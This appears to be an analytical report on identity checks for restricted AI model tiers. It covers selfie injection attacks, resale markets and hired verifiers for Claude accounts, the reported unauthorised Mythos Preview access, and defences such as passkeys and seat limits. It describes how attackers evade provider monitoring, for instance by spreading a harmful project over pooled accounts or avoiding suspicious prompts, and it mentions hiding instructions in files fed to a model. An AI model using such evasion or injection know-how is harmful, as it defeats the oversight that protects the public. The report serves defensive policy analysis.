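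Buyers have had little help from standards in judging the risk of injection attacks. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), covers only how to test the detection of presentation attacks, which take place at the camera during the selfie. A vendor can pass every test under it and truthfully advertise the result, yet have no evidence about whether its product detects injection.

NIST's guidelines go further by requiring providers to use technical controls that make it more likely the images come from a real camera, and to analyse all the images for signs of forgery. Providers must also test their image analysis on known fakes and, on request, tell clients how many it missed. But the guidelines set no maximum for the number missed, although they set one for other attacks.

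| Attack | NIST's limit | Covered by ISO/IEC 30107-3? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | At most 10% accepted | No |
| Presentation attack by an impostor | Under 7% accepted | Yes |
| Another person's face | At most 1 in 10,000 matched | No |
| Injection attack | Controls required, no limit | No |

NIST warns that live capture and liveness checks make injection attacks harder but cannot stop all of them. It recommends, but does not require, that providers authenticate the camera or the device.

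The European standards body CEN published a specification for testing injection defences, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024. It leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, so a vendor needs both tests to cover both kinds of attack. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the test laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026 and that an international standard is expected in 2027.

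That standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was a working draft when ISO/IEC described its scope. It will probably weight attacks by complexity, so that stopping a crude attack would count for less than stopping a difficult one, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A separate standard on testing deepfake detection is at an earlier stage; ISO/IEC lists it only as an approved work item.

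For now, an AI company that wants to know how well its check resists injection would do best to commission a test with the settings it uses, because it can't learn this from a certificate.

### What 27 million rejected selfies can show

Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) analyses slightly more than 27 million selfies that the company's liveness checks rejected in early 2026 for fraud-related reasons. It excludes failures from causes such as poor lighting.

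| | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

Presentation attacks made up 86.2% of the total, and 76.5% of the selfies involved no AI-generated content. Even attackers who used injection mostly sent videos of real people. Persona suggests they may want to avoid detectors of AI-generated content. It says many of the videos come from people who were tricked, or who were paid and didn't fully understand the purpose.

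The report is good evidence of what Persona catches, but it can't show that deepfakes and injection are minor problems. The figures cover only selfies that failed the check, so they leave out any attack that passed as an honest user.

Suppose all 27 million rejections were real attacks and Persona catches 98% of presentation attacks. The number of successful attacks would still depend on the share of injection attacks it catches, which the report does not give.

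| Share of injection attacks caught | Presentation attacks missed | Injection attacks missed | Injection as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | about 480,000 | about 80,000 | 14% |
| 50% | about 480,000 | about 3.75 million | 89% |

Both rows fit Persona's published counts exactly, but injection is a small part of the problem in one and nearly all of it in the other. A vendor that got worse at detecting injection would also report less of it.

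The counts may also be too high. Persona treats all of these failures as fraud, though some presumably came from honest users whose selfies looked suspicious. It also counts each attempt separately, so one person who tries ten times appears ten times. Thresholds differ between clients, so a selfie rejected at one might pass at another.

Trends in detected fraud are also hard to interpret. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, by Entrust, another identity vendor, reports that document fraud fell to 2.5%, the lowest rate in the report's eight-year history. Entrust attributes the fall to a decline in crude attempts, while convincing ones are becoming more common. That may be right, but the detected rate would also fall if forgers had got better at passing the check. Entrust's *Deepfakes, social engineering and injection attacks on the rise* (2025) reports that injection attacks rose 40% in a year,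 but some of that rise could come from better detection.

Testers can measure how many attacks get through only if they know beforehand which attempts are attacks. DHS knew because it supplied the fakes itself. NIST recommends that providers periodically commission similar independent tests. Vendors can also learn something from accounts that passed and later turned out to be fraudulent, but these don't include fraud that was never discovered.

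Persona probably also sees a different mix of attacks from the one AI companies face. Its clients come from many industries, and some lose only a few dollars when a fake gets through. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says high-quality AI selfies and injection attacks tend to appear when the target is valuable. Access to a model that can write working exploits is a valuable target, so an AI company should expect more of these attacks and fewer people holding up printed photos.

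### Whether extra layers raise the attacker's costs

Vendors reply that a check's tests should be judged together. Persona recommends combining image analysis with signals about the device, the user's behaviour, and similarities between applicants. An attacker with a perfect synthetic face might still be using a suspicious device, or a background that has already appeared in fifty other selfies.

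Combining document and selfie checks can reduce an attacker's chance of success. If a system only just meets NIST's limits, it accepts 10% of forged documents and 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. An attacker who has to beat both checks would succeed 0.7% of the time, if the two failures are independent. But a forger who puts his own photo on a fake passport has to beat only the document check, so his chance stays at 10%. Extra checks help against him only if they test something else, such as whether the same face has applied before under another name.

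Comparing applicants with one another works best against people who open many accounts. A fraud ring that submits thousands of selfies has to reuse faces, backgrounds or devices, and the vendor can link accounts through each reuse. Someone who needs one account and has one good forgery leaves much less to link. Layered checks therefore probably hinder resellers more than they hinder a single determined attacker. The materials are also cheap. Persona says it reported in early 2025 on marketplaces that sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12.

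Direct evidence for layering is limited. DHS tested each component separately, so its trials don't show how well a complete system performs. It is encouraging that two providers detected injection when they paired an ID with a selfie, particularly because Lavermicocca and colleagues found that the same companies were vulnerable in other parts of their service.

Research on new signals is at an early stage. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examined whether the way a phone moves during a selfie could help expose a fake video. The researchers, some of them at the Finnish identity company Candour, recorded 375 genuine selfie sessions from 30 people. Motion alone could confirm who was holding the phone with an error rate of about 1%, but only on the same device and in the same session. The researchers have not yet tested the method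 on real injection attacks.

A vendor could also re-check applicants after they have passed. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* for the Russian security site SecurityLab, reported that Persona introduced a feature in September called Escalated Verifications, which re-analyses suspicious checks after they are complete. In principle, a vendor that learns to recognise a new kind of forgery could go back and find earlier copies of it, so passing once would no longer guarantee lasting access.

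It isn't known whether Anthropic uses the feature or how often it catches anyone. Antipov notes that users in China complain of losing their accounts after verification, but this is weak evidence that re-checks work, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as registering from an unsupported location. A re-check also comes too late if the attacker needed only a few days. It presumably requires the vendor to keep documents and selfies for longer, while privacy critics want them kept for less time.

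Antipov found people in Chinese-language forums discussing AI-generated documents for passing Claude's check and complaining about their quality. Some account sellers had reportedly begun paying villagers in Indonesia to take the check in person instead. Nobody has independently confirmed those deals, but if the reports are right, these sellers found it easier to hire real people than to forge an identity.

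## Real people who verify accounts for someone else

A hired verifier passes an identity check with her own face and a genuine document, then hands the login to someone else. There is good evidence of a large resale market in Claude accounts, and weaker evidence that hired verifiers now supply some of those accounts. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary accounts, and no public case shows a hired verifier getting into a restricted tier.

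### Why better detection doesn't help

In the deals reported so far, a dealer finds someone willing to verify an account with her own identity for cash. She photographs her identity card, then turns her head and blinks for the camera. The dealer pays her and sells the login.

If a vendor's software rejected every forged document, mask and injected video, hired verifiers would pass as often as before. Demand for them would probably rise, because people who now rely on forgeries would need another way to pass.

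The check connects a person to a document at one moment, but the company needs to know who will use the account as long as it stays open. Device and network signals come closest to testing this. If the selfie came from a phone in Sumatra and every later request comes from a server in Singapore, someone else may be using the account. But honest people also travel and use VPNs, and a dealer can route the buyer's traffic through the verifier's country.

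A hired verifier also leaves a misleading record. If someone uses the account in an attack, investigators who ask the company for the owner's identity will get the name and face of the verifier, who has probably never met the attacker.

If the vendor detects the same face on several accounts, a dealer needs a new recruit for nearly every sale. That may be why some dealers reportedly travel from village to village.

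### A chain with many owners

Hired verifiers are one source of supply for a market that existed before Anthropic began checking identities. Qian divides the market into three links.

| Link | Who is in it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Account merchants, recruiters of verifiers, sellers of foreign phone numbers and payment cards | Produce working accounts |
| Resellers | Operators of "transfer stations", which are servers outside China | Forward customers' requests through a pool of accounts |
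| Customers | Developers, students, companies, smaller resellers | Pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay |

Few participants own more than one or two links, so the market survives the loss of any one of them. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller moves its customers to another account in the pool and buys a replacement.

Resellers plan for these losses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that a large reseller called CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. It also found that the top reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

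Starting such a business takes little skill. The programmer Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, noted that most resellers run one of two free programs, one-api and new-api. Both have legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's own requests over several accounts.

Resellers typically charge about 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. Besides splitting subscriptions between customers, they have several other ways to keep costs that low, according to Qian:

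- They register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new ones.
- They exploit discounts meant for companies and universities.
- Some use accounts paid for with stolen cards.

Some resellers also cheat their customers by forwarding requests to a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against about 84% for the real one. So someone who buys access to a restricted model can't be sure of getting it, although an attacker can test whether any exploits it produces work.

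### What the company can still see

A dealer may sell the whole login to one buyer. The company then sees the buyer's behaviour under someone else's name, but it can still learn over time what the buyer is doing. Pooled access through a transfer station hides much more from the company.

CNAS sorts the information available to an AI company into four kinds: prompts, customer identity, network connection and behaviour over time. When customers go through a transfer station, the company sees the identity of whoever registered the account, the reseller's connection, and a mixture of many customers' behaviour. Only the prompts arrive intact, because the model has to read them to answer.

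A filter that blocks requests for ransomware therefore works just as well on a resold account. But resold accounts make it harder for the company to notice when several harmless-looking requests add up to something dangerous. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across conversations and accounts, has exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian argues that Clio would have more trouble with an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocuous steps and sends them through different accounts.

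In a hypothetical example, a reseller spreads requests at random over 500 accounts, and an attacker sends 20 requests. There is about a 68% chance that no account gets more than one of them. A reviewer checking accounts one at a time would usually find at most one odd question in each, among hundreds of coding and translation tasks from other customers.

The company could look for related prompts across all its accounts, but only the reseller knows which ones came from the same person, and it has no reason to tell the company.

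### How strong the evidence is

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 700 per account, so no single account needed to behave unusually. One resale network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

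Anthropic had the logs and used several kinds of technical evidence to attribute each campaign. It also favours export controls on China, which the findings support, but that is little reason to doubt its count. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites some corroboration from OpenAI, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through disguised third-party routers. Just Security and CNAS both repeat Anthropic's account figures without independently confirming them.

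These accounts show how many the market could produce when it didn't need a real person for each one. They are not evidence of hired verifiers, because Anthropic didn't start asking for documents and selfies until April.

Fake sign-ups are still cheap where nobody checks identities. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) described more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trials, all from 251 internet addresses. Kirk, who works for the login-security company Okta, also found that a reseller called Poison Claude had nearly 900 active users and paid for their requests with promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service.

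An AI company could easily afford to replace 24,000 such accounts with verified ones, but doing so would be slow. Paying each verifier 100 yuan (about $14) would cost 2.4 million yuan in total, but a dealer who signed up 20 people a day would need 1,200 days. So identity checks have probably made bulk supply harder, even if they can't stop a particular buyer. The effect is smaller than this calculation implies, because Anthropic asks only some ordinary users to verify their identity.

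A figure from Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rough upper limit on the size of the market. According to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its rules, an amount TMTPost put at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The Russian business daily Ведомости attributed the money to buyers of unofficial access in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). That claim is too strong, because customers can break Anthropic's rules in many other ways.

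Evidence of verified accounts for sale begins in June. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, an investigation by WIRED, found Claude accounts for sale on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. According to TMTPost's summary of the investigation, some Telegram sellers described their accounts as already verified. These advertisements don't prove that a real person had verified the accounts or that buyers received them.

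The reports from November give more detail about where the verifiers come from. Antipov cites the Hong Kong outlet HK01, which found advertisements for accounts in the names of Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription. The unconfirmed reports of deals with villagers come from a viral post, covered by the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id, in which a dealer claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra to find recruits.

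Indonesian officials have since partly supported this. Murti (2026), in *39 WNA Dideportasi dari Bali, Ada Pemburu Data KTP untuk Registrasi AI*, reported that an immigration office in Bali deported 39 foreigners between 16 and 20 November. The grounds included gathering residents' identity-card data to register for AI services. A light feature in December, ifeng's *被Claude封号逼疯的中国人，已经飞去非洲农村收账号了* (2026), says that Indonesia detained the motorcycling dealer on suspicion of trading in citizens' data. It says he was then deported for work his visa didn't allow and banned for five years. If this is true, the recruiting was probably real. It is unclear how many of the accounts passed Anthropic's check, or how long they lasted.

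The Russian evidence is weaker. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), which relies entirely on one Telegram channel, Baza, reports that intermediaries pay citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to verify accounts for Russian users. The intermediaries find many of these people on building sites and charge the user 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, or about 320 to 400 yuan at November's exchange rate. The report is plausible because Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes users who lost their accounts after submitting Russian documents, which would create demand for someone else's. The price is also near the bottom of the range in the Indonesian advertisements.

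Reports from Africa are weaker still. Qian's account of agents recruiting verifiers in Africa and Latin America rests on informal conversations and desk research. As a precedent, she also pointed to the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Sellers on that market offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. The ifeng feature describes a villager in Burundi who sold her verification without knowing what Claude was, but the story reads more like an illustration than a documented case.

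Programmers make up much of this market, but attackers use it too. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers used cheap open models, and others used illicitly resold access. This supports Qian's claim that criminals can take the same route as a developer in Shanghai, though it doesn't show that hired verifiers had opened the accounts.

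### North Korean workers with American identities

American employers have faced the same problem for years, and court cases have documented it much better. North Korean IT workers, many of them based in China, use the names of real Americans to get remote jobs at American companies, and their salaries help fund the North Korean government.

The closest parallel to a hired verifier is Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man who pleaded guilty in 2025. In a video interview with one employer, he showed his own driving licence and passport. He got the job, then let an accomplice in Shenyang, China, log in and do the work. According to the US Justice Department, at least 13 companies paid more than $970,000 for work Vong had not done.

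Three other Americans pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities and keeping employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. One, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the other two received a few thousand dollars each.

From her home in Arizona, Christina Chapman helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, in a scheme that brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The scheme used 68 stolen identities rather than willingly lent ones, so her case is better evidence about disguising a worker's location than about hiring people to verify accounts.

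These employers had more chances to notice than an AI company has. They could put a worker on a video call, ask about last week's project or invite him to the office. Chapman's scheme still ran for about three years. An AI company usually sees only the text an account sends, and it often expects that text to come from a program.

The comparison is less worrying in two respects. A salary can pay for a more elaborate deception than most Claude users would finance, and Americans who lend their identities risk prison, which probably raises their price and deters many people. But a villager in Sumatra faces much less legal risk and may not understand that she is taking any.

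### What a day of access costs

A reseller who regularly loses accounts cares less about the price of each account than about its cost per day of access. A 2,400-yuan account that is banned after 10 days costs 240 yuan a day.

| Days before a ban | Account costing 350 yuan | Account costing 2,400 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 yuan a day | 2,400 yuan a day |
| 10 | 35 | 240 |
| 30 | about 12 | 80 |
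| 180 | about 2 | about 13 |

Nobody has published how long resold accounts usually last. TMTPost collected anecdotes from Chinese users, some of whom kept an account for more than a year while others lost a new one within a month. It also reported that Anthropic had banned some accounts within two hours after users began extracting training data with them. How long an account lasts probably depends more on how the buyer uses it than on who verified it.

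According to ifeng, dealers resell a $20 Claude Pro account, verified by someone else, for $30 to $80. The $10 to $60 markup covers the verification and the dealer's profit, and the higher prices also include help with network settings or a later identity check. One dealer said verifiers got at least 100 yuan each, but he had an obvious reason to make the payment sound fair.

Sharing an account reduces the cost further. If 20 customers use the 2,400-yuan account for its 10 days, each pays the equivalent of 12 yuan a day. A company can therefore try to raise the price of an account, shorten its life or reduce the number of people who can share it.

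| Defence | What it changes | How a dealer or reseller might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Better forgery detection | Price, if forgers switch to hiring people | Carry on, since real people still pass |
| A limit on accounts per person | Price | Recruit more people |
| A required security key | Price | Register a key and keep it, or post it to the buyer |
| Surprise selfie checks | Lifetime | Keep the verifier on call |
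| Detection of resale traffic | Lifetime and sharing | Put fewer customers on each account |
| Limits on use | Sharing | Buy more accounts |
| Prosecution of dealers | Price | Move to another country |

Surprise selfie checks deserve the most attention because they test whether the verified person is still involved. The deadline would hinder dealers more than the added expense. If a verifier wanted another 100 yuan for each selfie and the company asked for one every 10 days, the cost of access would rise by only 10 yuan a day. But the dealer would have to find her, with her phone, before the deadline. A one-hour deadline would be hard to meet in a remote village, though it would also catch honest users who were asleep or on a plane.

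Kirk recommends passkeys, which tie a login to a device, because criminals can't produce or share them in bulk. Okta had not seen any passkeys in the fake sign-up campaigns it tracks, which is encouraging for their use against bots. But a dealer sitting beside a real person verifying an account could register his own key during the sign-up, and a reseller could keep it next to the server. The key would prove that the same device was still in use, but not that the verified person was using it.

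Cutting an account's life from 10 days to 5 doubles a reseller's cost per day, but an attacker who needs the account for only three days pays no more than before. Monitoring has to catch his first suspicious requests to stop him, and those may look less suspicious because the person who verified the account has a clean record.

### The restricted tiers

The closest public report to a case involving a restricted tier is from February, when Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. So people had already posed as security researchers to get into Claude. But this was before the Cyber Verification Program existed, and Anthropic didn't say what access they gained.

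The lack of a public case is only weakly reassuring. Anthropic's three tiers are two months old, companies have little incentive to publicise such a failure, and a hired verifier who succeeds looks like an honest customer.

An account with access to restricted capabilities would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and its misuse would be harder to contain. Because the filters on these accounts are looser, the company relies more on monitoring, which works less well when someone other than the verified person is using the account.

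A dealer would also need a different kind of recruit. Applicants for Defense Access have to describe their security work, so someone who has just learned to use a smartphone would make a poor candidate. A security student or an underpaid analyst with a real work history would be more convincing. If such a person charged 35,000 yuan, a hundred times the price of the cheapest account in the Indonesian advertisements, and the account lasted 30 days, access would cost about 1,170 yuan a day. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, though few programmers would pay it for a coding assistant.

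Red Team Access requires an organisation, so the dealer would need a firm as well as a person to pass the identity check. The North Korean cases suggest that a firm can be faked. In charges announced in June 2025, American prosecutors alleged that one group had set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make overseas workers look like employees of legitimate businesses. The group had allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. One was a California defence contractor, where a conspirator overseas allegedly reached files under US export controls. A new shell company would lack the evidence of past security work that Anthropic wants to see, so an attacker might do better to buy or bribe a small firm that already has it.

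## How access escapes after an applicant is approved

A firm that passes every check can still lose control of its access. Someone may steal a login, colleagues may share one, a former employee may keep a key, or a customer may reach the model through the firm's product. Access can also escape through an AI company's own contractors, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the best-known case so far. A stricter identity check on applicants would not have prevented that case and would do little about the other routes.

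### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to eleven outside launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

On the same day, a handful of people whom Anthropic had not approved reportedly began using the model too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, on 21 April. The longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explains how they got in. They belonged to a private Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models. One of them had permission to use models and software for contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where Anthropic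 had put the new model, based partly on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

If the account is correct, the underlying weakness was that the contractor's permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models also worked for one the contractor wasn't supposed to have. Several headlines attributed the access to the guessed address, but the address would presumably have been useless without the contractor's permissions.

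The group said it wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. It reportedly gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity prompts to make Anthropic less likely to notice. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

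Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor environment, a system used by one of the outside firms that help develop its models. It had found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the activity seemed to involve an external development platform rather than the systems that serve Anthropic's customers.

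The rest depends mostly on one unnamed person, apparently the contractor, who had an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless. Bloomberg also saw documents, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it can't show what the group had done with the model over the previous two weeks.

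Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear when the company learned of the access, when it cut the group off, and whether anyone else had used the same route. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it heard about the problem from outside, perhaps from Bloomberg. If so, the company had not noticed two weeks of regular use.

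David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". That is reasonable, although this leak apparently came through a vendor rather than one of those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but this is a guess. A state would have had to recruit or deceive somebody with access, whereas the Discord group already had such a person among its members.

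### Why a stricter identity check would not have helped

The contractor never applied to Project Glasswing, so no check on Glasswing applicants, however strict, would have involved this person at all.

If Anthropic had also required a passport and a live selfie from everyone who worked for its vendors, the contractor would presumably have passed, as a real person with a real job and a legitimate reason to use Anthropic's systems. A background check might not have helped either, because criminal records don't show whether someone is interested in unreleased models.

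A separate permission for each model would have had a better chance. The contractor's login would then have opened only the models needed for the evaluation work, and correctly guessing Mythos's location would not have been enough to gain access. Anthropic could also have set an alarm for any account that used a model not assigned to it. The alarm would work even if the user asked only for simple websites, which a filter for dangerous prompts would ignore. That filter would still have some value against a more dangerous intruder, who would have to ask the model for an exploit to get one.

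The Next Web described the case as as much a failure of vendor security as of model governance, because the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. That requirement covers partners, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic now holds its vendors to the same standard.

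### Four ways to lose an approved account

The other routes start with a customer whom the company was right to approve. They differ in who knows what is going on.

- **Theft.** The approved user doesn't know. An attacker may trick her into typing her password on a fake login page, or use malware to copy the session token that keeps her browser logged in. He may also find an API key, the string of characters that lets a program use the model, in code that she has published by mistake.
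- **Sharing.** The approved user knows and usually means no harm. She might lend her login to a colleague who is still waiting for approval.
- **Leaving.** An employee had every right to the access last week, but has since changed jobs and still has a working login or key.
- **Serving customers.** The firm itself passes on the access by building the model into something it sells. The AI company sees the firm's account and may never learn who the customers are.

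A reseller's account can look much the same from outside, but its owner intended to hand over the access from the start. In these four cases, the approved firm usually has its own reasons to cooperate with the AI company, which makes the problem easier.

### Hardware passkeys

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber program to log in with a physical security key. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*).

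A password works for anyone who learns it. A hardware passkey relies on a secret that never leaves the security key. The key uses this secret to answer a challenge from the website, and it also checks that the website is the real one. A fake login page therefore gets nothing an attacker could use elsewhere, even if it relays messages between the victim and the real site.

This blocks almost all phishing, as long as the account has no easier way to get in. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting, which members must turn on, also lets them switch off weaker fallback methods. An attacker could target any that a member leaves on.

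Passkeys protect less against the other kinds of theft. They secure the login, but malware can copy a session token afterwards. The attacker can then use the session until it expires or OpenAI asks for the passkey again. Asking often would help, though users would find it somewhat annoying.

They also only partly prevent sharing. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks can pass a key back and forth. Sharing with someone in another city is harder, though the owner can still log in and leave the session open for a friend to control remotely. The article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, argues that they make a compromised account much harder and more expensive to resell. This is probably right for accounts stolen from their owners.

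OpenAI's rule covers individual members. People who get access through an employer presumably depend on how well the employer protects its own logins.

### Short-lived keys

A passkey needs a person to touch a device, so it doesn't suit a program that calls the model thousands of times overnight. Such programs have usually authenticated with an API key, and anyone who copies the key can use it from anywhere.

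For Defense Access, Anthropic's developer console currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will not allow API keys in that tier at all. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require organisations to turn off API keys in the console. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a temporary credential, so the organisation has no permanent key to lose.

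A seven-day key stolen at a random point before it expires will work for another three and a half days on average. That is a great improvement on a key that never expires, but someone who wants a single working exploit may need only an afternoon. Eliminating keys is therefore much better than making them expire sooner. Even without keys, an attacker who controls the firm's server can request temporary credentials just as the firm's own program would.

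Expiry also helps with people who leave. If a former employee copied a key on her last day, it stops working within a week, even if nobody at the firm remembers it. But if the firm forgets to close her account, she can log in and, while the tier still allows keys, perhaps make a new one.

### Seat limits

Every administrator counts towards the limits of 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces (the separate areas of an account in the console) until it is back within the limit. This gives administrators a strong reason to keep the list short, but adding one person too many during an emergency could cut off the whole team.

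Only members of the team named in the application may hold seats in these two tiers. If a company uses outside testers, Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply for itself. This blocks a variant of the Mythos route in which a contractor uses the access of the customer that hired her.

To illustrate the effect of a limit, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in each year.

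| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 2.5% |
| 75 | about 7% |
| 3,000 | about 95% |
| 15,000 (200 firms with 75 seats each) | almost certain, with about 15 leaks expected |

A limit keeps the risk at each firm fairly small, but it can't keep the total risk small if the program keeps adding firms. Lindner's remark about Glasswing would apply here too. Anthropic should expect some leaks from a large program even if nearly everyone in it is careful, so how quickly it notices them also matters.

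Seat limits can also encourage sharing. Red Team Access allows a firm 75 seats, so if it has 80 penetration testers, the easiest solution is for a few of them to use a colleague's login. The console counts accounts, so it would still show 75. One seat holder could also run a program on behalf of the whole office.

Defense Access has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to everybody on the plan, and the firm has no way to restrict it to some of them. If a company has 60 people on its plan, one approved application loosens the safeguards for all 60, including the sales staff. The identity check apparently covers only the person who applies, so the other 59 get access through their own accounts without being checked. An attacker can then try 60 logins instead of one.

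### Devices, networks and background checks

For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that its people use company-domain accounts and organisation-controlled devices, and that it restricts outbound network connections and carries out background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one central login for all work accounts) and managed devices with malware protection.

Controlled devices help prevent session theft, which passkeys don't, but they do little if a tester can also log in from her home computer. Limiting what staff can install makes it harder for malware to get onto a laptop, and restricting outbound connections makes it harder for that malware to send a stolen token to an attacker.

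These controls also make it easier to end access when an employee leaves. The firm can take back the laptop and close the company email account. With single sign-on, it can shut off everything at once, so nobody has to remember to close the Claude account separately.

Background checks are meant to catch employees who intend to misuse their access. They can flag someone with a relevant criminal record, but not someone with a clean record who is curious or careless, or who later needs money. They also depend on the employee being who she claims to be, and North Korean IT workers got jobs at hundreds of American companies under other people's names.

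### Customers of an approved firm

A firm needs a second approval before it can serve clients, and that approval covers only one service or product. The firm has to provide a security contact and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It divides these services and products into three types.

| Type of offering | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
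| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, for example | Not yet available |

The three types fit Anthropic's argument that direct access to the model is the riskiest arrangement. In a managed service, staff also have a chance to notice a suspicious job.

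Constrained products are the harder case, because Anthropic's conditions do not mention a person who reviews each result. Suppose a firm sells a tool that analyses suspicious files. The customer can't type a prompt, but he chooses the file and could hide instructions in it, hoping the model will follow them. If he can't see the raw output, he will have trouble telling whether this worked. Limiting these products to Defense Access also reduces what he could gain, and Anthropic can examine the retained data later.

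A firm could serve customers without permission. Anthropic treats that as a violation of the program's terms and grounds for removal, but it has to detect the violation first. Customers' requests arrive through the firm's account and may look like the firm's own work. The console makes detection somewhat easier because firms can keep customer traffic in a workspace without special access, so signs of many unrelated customers in the workspace with special access would be suspicious. Team plans don't allow that separation, and Anthropic tells firms on those plans not to serve customers from the account until it has approved the offering.

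Customers who use Claude through certain third-party platforms can also link their accounts to Anthropic's verification portal and apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves. They go through the same checks as direct applicants, and the platform doesn't have to share its own access.

### What the company enforces and what it takes on trust

Some of these controls work even if the customer is dishonest or disorganised, but others depend on the customer doing what it said it would.

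| Control | Route it mainly closes | How the AI company knows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardware passkey | Phished passwords | Login requires it |
| Anthropic's rules on API keys | Stolen keys, keys that leavers keep | Console keeps a workspace inactive until it complies |
| Limits of 75 and 25 seats | Spread of access within a firm | Console counts the seats |
| Named team members only | Lending seats to outsiders | Firm's administrator decides whom to add |
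| Phishing-resistant login at Anthropic's customers | Phished passwords | Firm attests to it |
| Controlled devices and network restrictions | Stolen sessions, leavers' laptops | Firm attests to them |
| Background checks | Malicious employees | Firm attests to them |
| Separate approval for client work | Unvetted customers | Anthropic reviews the plan, then relies on the terms |

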